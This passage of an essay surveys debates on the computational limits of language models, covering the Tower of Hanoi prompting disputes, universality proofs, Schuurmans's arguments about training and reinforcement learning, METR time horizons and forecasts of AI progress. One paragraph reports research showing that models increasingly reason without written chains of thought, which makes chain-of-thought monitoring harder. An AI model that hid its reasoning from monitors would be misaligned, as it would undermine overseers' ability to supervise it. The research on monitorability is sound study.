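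Lawsen also pointed to limits on output length. But at 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550. Lawsen attributes the earlier collapse to models cutting long answers short before reaching the limit. In a small number of trials, several models did very well when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. This is a different test, because an interpreter carries out the 32,767 moves.

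Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of it working in dialogue did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often cycling through legal moves without making progress. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

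These results support Lewandowski and colleagues to some extent, because success depended heavily on how the researchers posed the task. But two sensible changes to the prompt did not fix the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. However many prompts fail, another might work, so the claim that a suitable prompt exists is compatible with any benchmark result. It therefore can't explain why a model fails at eight disks but not at five.

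All the models in this dispute date from the first half of 2025 and are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the points at which they fail don't show the limits of current systems. In mathematics, the general sceptical claim is clearly out of date. The most obvious evidence is the complexity proofs that Lance Fortnow reported in the autumn of 2026, which required newer models. Nobody could have predicted this change from universality, because it applies equally to Llama 4 and to a random network of dimension 64.

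### Existence, search and cost

When a model fails at a computable task, a prompt that would make it succeed may exist, but people may be unable to find it, or it may take too much computation to run. The theorem shows only that such a prompt exists, and only for a model with no limit on its output length. If the model must answer in a single forward pass, the TC0 bound applies, and some failures on long inputs would be inherent under standard assumptions.

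Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that finding a prompt can be hard, especially when it has to be long and has little structure, and that automated methods also struggle with long prompts. Their own search had the unusual advantage that they could test each candidate prompt completely with 1,857 queries and see from the model's mistakes exactly which rules still needed work. For a task such as planning a delivery network, no finite list of cases would prove a prompt correct.

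The simulation in the proof is far too slow for practical use, mainly because of its moves to the right. More efficient prompts certainly exist for most tasks, but the proof doesn't show how to find them.

The January paper ends with Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's hope for a universal language in which people could settle any question by calculation. Lewandowski and colleagues see language models as an approximation to this. They concede that undecidability rules out the full vision, because no algorithm can answer every mathematical question. They also concede that computational complexity restricts what users can elicit in practice. This second concession supports much of the sceptics' case, since a practical limit is enough to make a model a poor planner.

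### What the sceptics are claiming

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), written for a philosophy workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they are based on. The first three columns of the table below follow this scheme, and the last compares each claim with the universality proofs.

| Kind of limit | Claim about human-level language | An example | Do the universality proofs answer it? |
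|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | No Turing machine can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems | No, since they only make the model equal to a Turing machine |
| Complexity | A machine could produce it, but would take far too long | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem, that of working out what an action leaves unchanged | No, since they ignore running time |
| Learnability | Models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Yann LeCun's argument that models need a world model | No, since they concern what fixed weights can do |
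| Representation capacity | The models cannot represent the necessary computation | The "stochastic parrots" comparison with n-gram models | Yes, given extended decoding and unlimited steps |
| Category error | It is not a computational process at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning | No |

The fourth row depends on the decoding method more than Guerzhoy allows. Guerzhoy writes that an n-gram model with a fixed n cannot add two arbitrary integers. That is true under ordinary decoding, but under extended decoding a 4-gram table can run any addition algorithm. Anyone arguing about what a model can represent therefore has to specify the loop the model runs in.

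Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are about learnability, even when they seem to be about something stronger. The Apple results are also best read as being about learnability. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suspect that models did badly on River Crossing because large examples of it are rare on the web. Programmability also depends largely on learning, because training determines which plain-English requests a model can turn into the right computation.

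Neither side has a theorem that settles the question of learnability. Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof in 2024 that machine learning cannot feasibly produce human-like intelligence. According to Guerzhoy, the proof shows only that some functions are infeasible to learn, not that human language is one of them.

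## 2025 and 2026: what the theory of computation says about training and forecasts

Schuurmans also concludes from his view of language models as computers that the laws of computation limit what training can teach them. In the abstract of a public lecture in Toronto, *Large Language Models and Computation* (2025), he wrote that post-training, the stage after a model's first training on text, "faces severe computational limits", but that accounting for them can improve results. He made the case in more detail in spring 2026 at the Institute for Mathematical and Statistical Innovation (IMSI) in Chicago. The fullest public account of that talk is the institute's article *Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

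### Explaining an algorithm and running it

His example is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route between two points in a network. The algorithm keeps a provisional distance from the start for every point it has reached. At each step it takes the unfinished point with the smallest distance, makes that distance final, and checks whether going through that point shortens the route to any of its neighbours.

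Suppose the roads are S–A (4 km), S–B (1 km), B–A (2 km), A–T (1 km) and B–T (6 km), and the task is to get from S to T.

| Point made final | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 1 | unknown |
| B | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| T | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The best route is S–B–A–T, at 4 km. A language model can explain all this fluently. But Schuurmans argues that if it has to execute the algorithm on a new graph by writing out every step, something must go wrong once the graph is large enough.

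That "must" is too strong as a statement about computational power. With a fixed window and ordinary decoding, a model fails at some size, as any machine with limited memory does. But his proofs imply that Llama 4, under extended decoding and with the right starting string, would run Dijkstra's algorithm correctly on a graph of any size. The example concerns how a model behaves when someone describes the graph in English, where small error rates are enough to cause failure. A model that gets 99.9 percent of steps right has about a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, and almost no chance of completing 10,000.

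It is also hard to test whether a model has executed a procedure or taken a shortcut. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which up to 1,024 people stand in a line. The prompt lists who is in front of whom for each neighbouring pair, in shuffled order, and the question is about the two people at the ends. The researchers acknowledge that a model can answer from a single premise, without following the chain of up to 1,023 links, because the person at the front never appears behind anyone.

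### Demonstrations in the wrong order

Developers often try to close such gaps by training a model on worked solutions. Schuurmans tested this on problems in propositional logic that amount to finding a path through a directed graph. Accuracy reached about 90 percent when the solutions followed the order of the computation, but fell to chance when the same correct steps appeared in scrambled order.

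For example, suppose A is true and the rules are "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then D", along with many others that lead nowhere useful. An ordered proof derives B, then C, then D, and each line needs only the line before it and one rule. A scrambled proof might begin with "C gives D". To write that line first, a model must already have done the whole search to determine that the proof passes through C. Training then rewards the model for writing lines that look like a proof.

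Schuurmans doesn't seem to have published this experiment, and IMSI doesn't give the model's size or the length of the problems. The result is plausible, though, because it agrees with the permutation experiments of He and colleagues, where accuracy also stayed at chance when the chains left out intermediate products.

The order of the lines in a finished chain matters much less. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of completed reasoning chains and had models extract the answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy of two large models did not change. Once the chain is finished, the computation is over, and the model only has to find the result in the text. The evidence is mixed on how the order of the problem statement affects accuracy. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), one model given twelve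 rules scored 80.5 percent when the rules followed the order of the proof and 57.2 percent when they were shuffled. But in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), shuffling helped on one family of problems.

Well-ordered demonstrations can teach a general procedure, at least in a simple case. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) studied a one-layer attention model that learns to solve linear regression by gradient descent, which improves an estimate through repeated small corrections. They define α = L/D and φ = (M/D)·(K−1), where D is the number of unknowns, L the number of examples in each problem, M the number of training problems and K the number of demonstrated steps. When D is large and φ exceeds both 1 and 1/α, the model learns the exact update rule and can continue correctly past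 the steps it saw in training.

With 96 unknowns, 192 examples per problem and two-step demonstrations, the threshold is about 96 training problems. With 60 examples per problem, it rises to about 154. Below the threshold, errors can accumulate or grow exponentially as the model takes more steps, and when examples are scarce, adding demonstrations can at first make long runs worse. According to IMSI's summary, Schuurmans holds that the standard tools are "structurally incapable" of closing the gap. This result contradicts that as a general claim, although it concerns linear regression, where each step is easy and always has the same form.

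### The first move and the value of a position

A demonstration can list the steps in the right order and still leave out the computation needed to find them. A model trained on shortest routes, written from start to finish, has to write "B" first in the example above. But if the road from B to A were 5 km long, the best route would be S–A–T, and the model would have to write "A" first. The right first move therefore depends on a road that doesn't touch the starting point. Schuurmans argues that a model trained this way learns plausible moves instead of optimal ones, because a forward pass can do only a fixed amount of computation, while the amount the task requires grows with the graph.

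A single pass has constant depth, but its total work grows roughly with the square of the input length because attention compares every position with every other. "Constant budget" is therefore not quite accurate, but the argument can be repaired by using constant depth instead. Suppose two one-way roads leave the start. One certainly reaches the destination but is extremely long, and the other is short if it gets there at all. The second is the better first move exactly when it connects to the destination. Choosing the first move is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a path exists, which one pass cannot do at every input length if TC0 ≠ NL.

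The remedy is to let the model compute before it outputs its move, and it may not need demonstrations of how to do this. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained models on final answers alone, starting with easy problems and gradually moving to harder ones. The models learned to produce useful intermediate vectors, which they took back as input in place of words, and solved parity, graph reachability and multi-digit addition this way.

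Schuurmans makes a similar argument against value-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, favouring those that score well. A value-based method also estimates the score to expect from the rest of a half-finished attempt. An exact estimate requires solving the rest of the problem, and the computation needed for that grows faster than the length of what remains. Schuurmans thinks a single pass therefore gives estimates that no actual policy could satisfy, and that value-based methods get worse as one model trains on many different tasks.

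The correction about depth applies here too, since a growing amount of computation rules out a one-pass estimate only if the work is also serial. Approximate values may be good enough for training, and an estimator could write out reasoning before giving a number. So the argument explains why we shouldn't expect exact values from one pass, but it doesn't show that value-based training has to fail.

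### Why reinforcement learning might never find the answer

Policy gradient is the most widely used method for training reasoning. The model samples several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. Schuurmans grants that this has an advantage over demonstrations. The model wrote every step itself, so the text contains no leaps that a forward pass could not have made. He credits this advantage for the measurable gains on reasoning benchmarks.

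But accuracy often rises, levels off and then collapses. Most researchers blame a loss of randomness, in which the model settles on one kind of answer too early and stops exploring. They have tried to prevent this by limiting the size of each update, comparing answers in groups or adding noise. Schuurmans thinks they have misdiagnosed the problem. If most of the probability has already moved away from the correct solutions, adding noise only widens the search around incorrect ones.

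Part of the theory comes from *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), which he wrote with Jincheng Mei and others. The paper considers the simplest setting, a repeated choice among a fixed set of actions with fixed rewards. If the learner chooses the same action every time and the probability of choosing anything else falls like 1/t^α after t steps, that action's committal rate is α. They proved that if any suboptimal action has a committal rate above 1, the learner has a positive probability of choosing it forever.

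Two sequences show what changes at a committal rate of 1. Suppose the chance of trying something else is 1/4 at the first step, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which is a committal rate of 2. The probability of never trying anything else is then exactly 1/2, so half of all runs never find the best action and the expected time to find it is infinite. Now suppose the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which is a committal rate of 1. The probability of still being stuck after k steps is 1/(k+1), which falls to zero, so every run escapes eventually. But the average waiting time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is also infinite.

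The second case matters because the learner can escape. Mei, Schuurmans and others proved in 2023 that the plain stochastic gradient method reaches the best action in this setting. An infinite average is also a poor guide to a typical run. In the second sequence, half of all runs escape at the first step and 90 percent within nine. Developers can stop a bad run and start another, and a pretrained model begins much closer to good answers than a learner that knows nothing. So a method can usually work well even if its expected time is unbounded.

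*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) gives problems on which the method is exponentially slow even with the exact gradient, so random sampling isn't the only source of delay. This supports Schuurmans's view that slow progress can come from the direction of learning rather than from too little exploration. But these problems were specially constructed, and nobody has shown that the tasks used to train language models resemble them.

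### Two tentative remedies

Schuurmans offers two ideas that he calls speculative. The first is that models may need to learn to address and reuse memory, as ordinary algorithms do, to generalise properly. When Dijkstra's algorithm lowers the distance to A from 4 to 3, an ordinary program overwrites the old number. A chain of thought leaves both numbers in the text, and the model has to work out which is current. The longer the chain, the more outdated numbers the model has to ignore.

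A small model provides some early evidence for this. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes a looped transformer with 7 million parameters that learns how much of each update to accept. The memory that carries information between loops stays the same size however many times the model loops. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, the model reached 97.9 percent accuracy and kept improving past 20,000 effective steps. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, it scored only 13.6 percent with two attempts per puzzle.

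The second idea is to penalise redundancy in reasoning chains during training. Developers often penalise length, but Schuurmans considers redundancy the real fault. He would base the penalty on the gap between a chain and its shortest compressed equivalent. It is unclear how to measure this gap. No algorithm can compute the shortest description of every text, so training would need an approximation. Taken literally, the penalty would also apply to a faithful run of Dijkstra's algorithm, because the graph and a short program are enough to regenerate the text. A workable version would have to distinguish steps the computation needs from steps that only repeat earlier ones.

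### What the models of late 2026 do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. They found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

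These measurements cover more than the transformer itself because, as METR explains, each model works inside software that gives it tools and manages a loop of actions and results. With these tools, a model can solve Schuurmans's example by writing a program. Dijkstra's algorithm takes about twenty lines of Python, and the same lines work for ten points or ten million. The interpreter then executes every step exactly, so being able to explain a standard algorithm is nearly enough to get it executed. The interpreter also overwrites old values, which provides the reusable memory that Schuurmans wants, though outside the model, much as his 2023 design did.

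Tools do not remove the difficulty where nobody knows which algorithm to run. An agent still has to recognise the problem, get the data into a usable form and notice when a result is wrong. METR's measure reflects these abilities more than the number of steps a model can execute. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault.

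Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), found that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes of architecture also improve the ability. The researchers worry that developers will find it harder to supervise models by reading their reasoning. A post by draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (5 December 2026), collected further evidence for the link with perplexity.

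This is consistent with the TC0 bound, which leaves plenty of room for improvement on problems of realistic size. The improvement also doesn't require much more depth. Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, after press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, most of the improvement in one-pass reasoning since 2023 must have come from what the layers learned to do. A looped model would exceed the bound only if the number of loops grew with the input.

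### Two forecasts that do not follow

In June 2024, a forum post titled *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* connected this theory to forecasts of artificial general intelligence. It argued that if language models cannot reason generally, and neither more scale nor added tools can fix this, then at least one breakthrough must come first and short timelines are less plausible. As evidence for a limit, it cited the models' poor results at the time on rearranging blocks, scheduling meetings and solving ARC's visual puzzles. As evidence against one, it cited Merrill and Sabharwal's result on chains of thought and, in an edit that October, Schuurmans's 2024 paper.

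In the post, the author wrote that the two results don't show that trained models learn general reasoning, only that nobody can rule it out, and gave a 65 percent chance that the existing architecture, with tools, would become able to do original AI research. Within four months, the evidence for a limit was weaker. OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on the block problems, including disguised versions, and the author moved towards thinking that language models can reason generally. In late 2026, AI systems are proving open theorems in complexity theory, and METR has estimated that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America.

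The TC0 bound on transformers does not imply that their progress will stall, so a cruder pessimistic argument based on it fails. The bound applies to exact answers at every input length from a single pass, while the systems in METR's tests write, reread and run programs. The bound also stayed the same throughout the recent gains. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the puzzle benchmark. The bound held for both models, so it cannot explain the difference, and it does not show when improvement should end. It does support the narrower prediction that fixed-depth models will still need written steps or tools for long serial problems.

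Universality also doesn't support the optimistic forecast that nothing is out of reach for models. Llama 4 was equally universal, and universality doesn't cover running time or learning. METR's new tests include work whose quality no program can check. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer could certainly print a useful evaluation, since it is a finite text. The difficulty may be in training, because reinforcement learning is hardest to apply where good work is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Schuurmans makes neither forecast in the 2025 abstract or in IMSI's account of his talk.

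Measured trends are a better guide than either theorem, but they involve assumptions too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress in ability. One commenter on the 2024 post argued that evidence of a limit in language models makes forecasts more uncertain but not necessarily longer, because if the models lack some essential ingredient, a smaller system that has it might overtake them.
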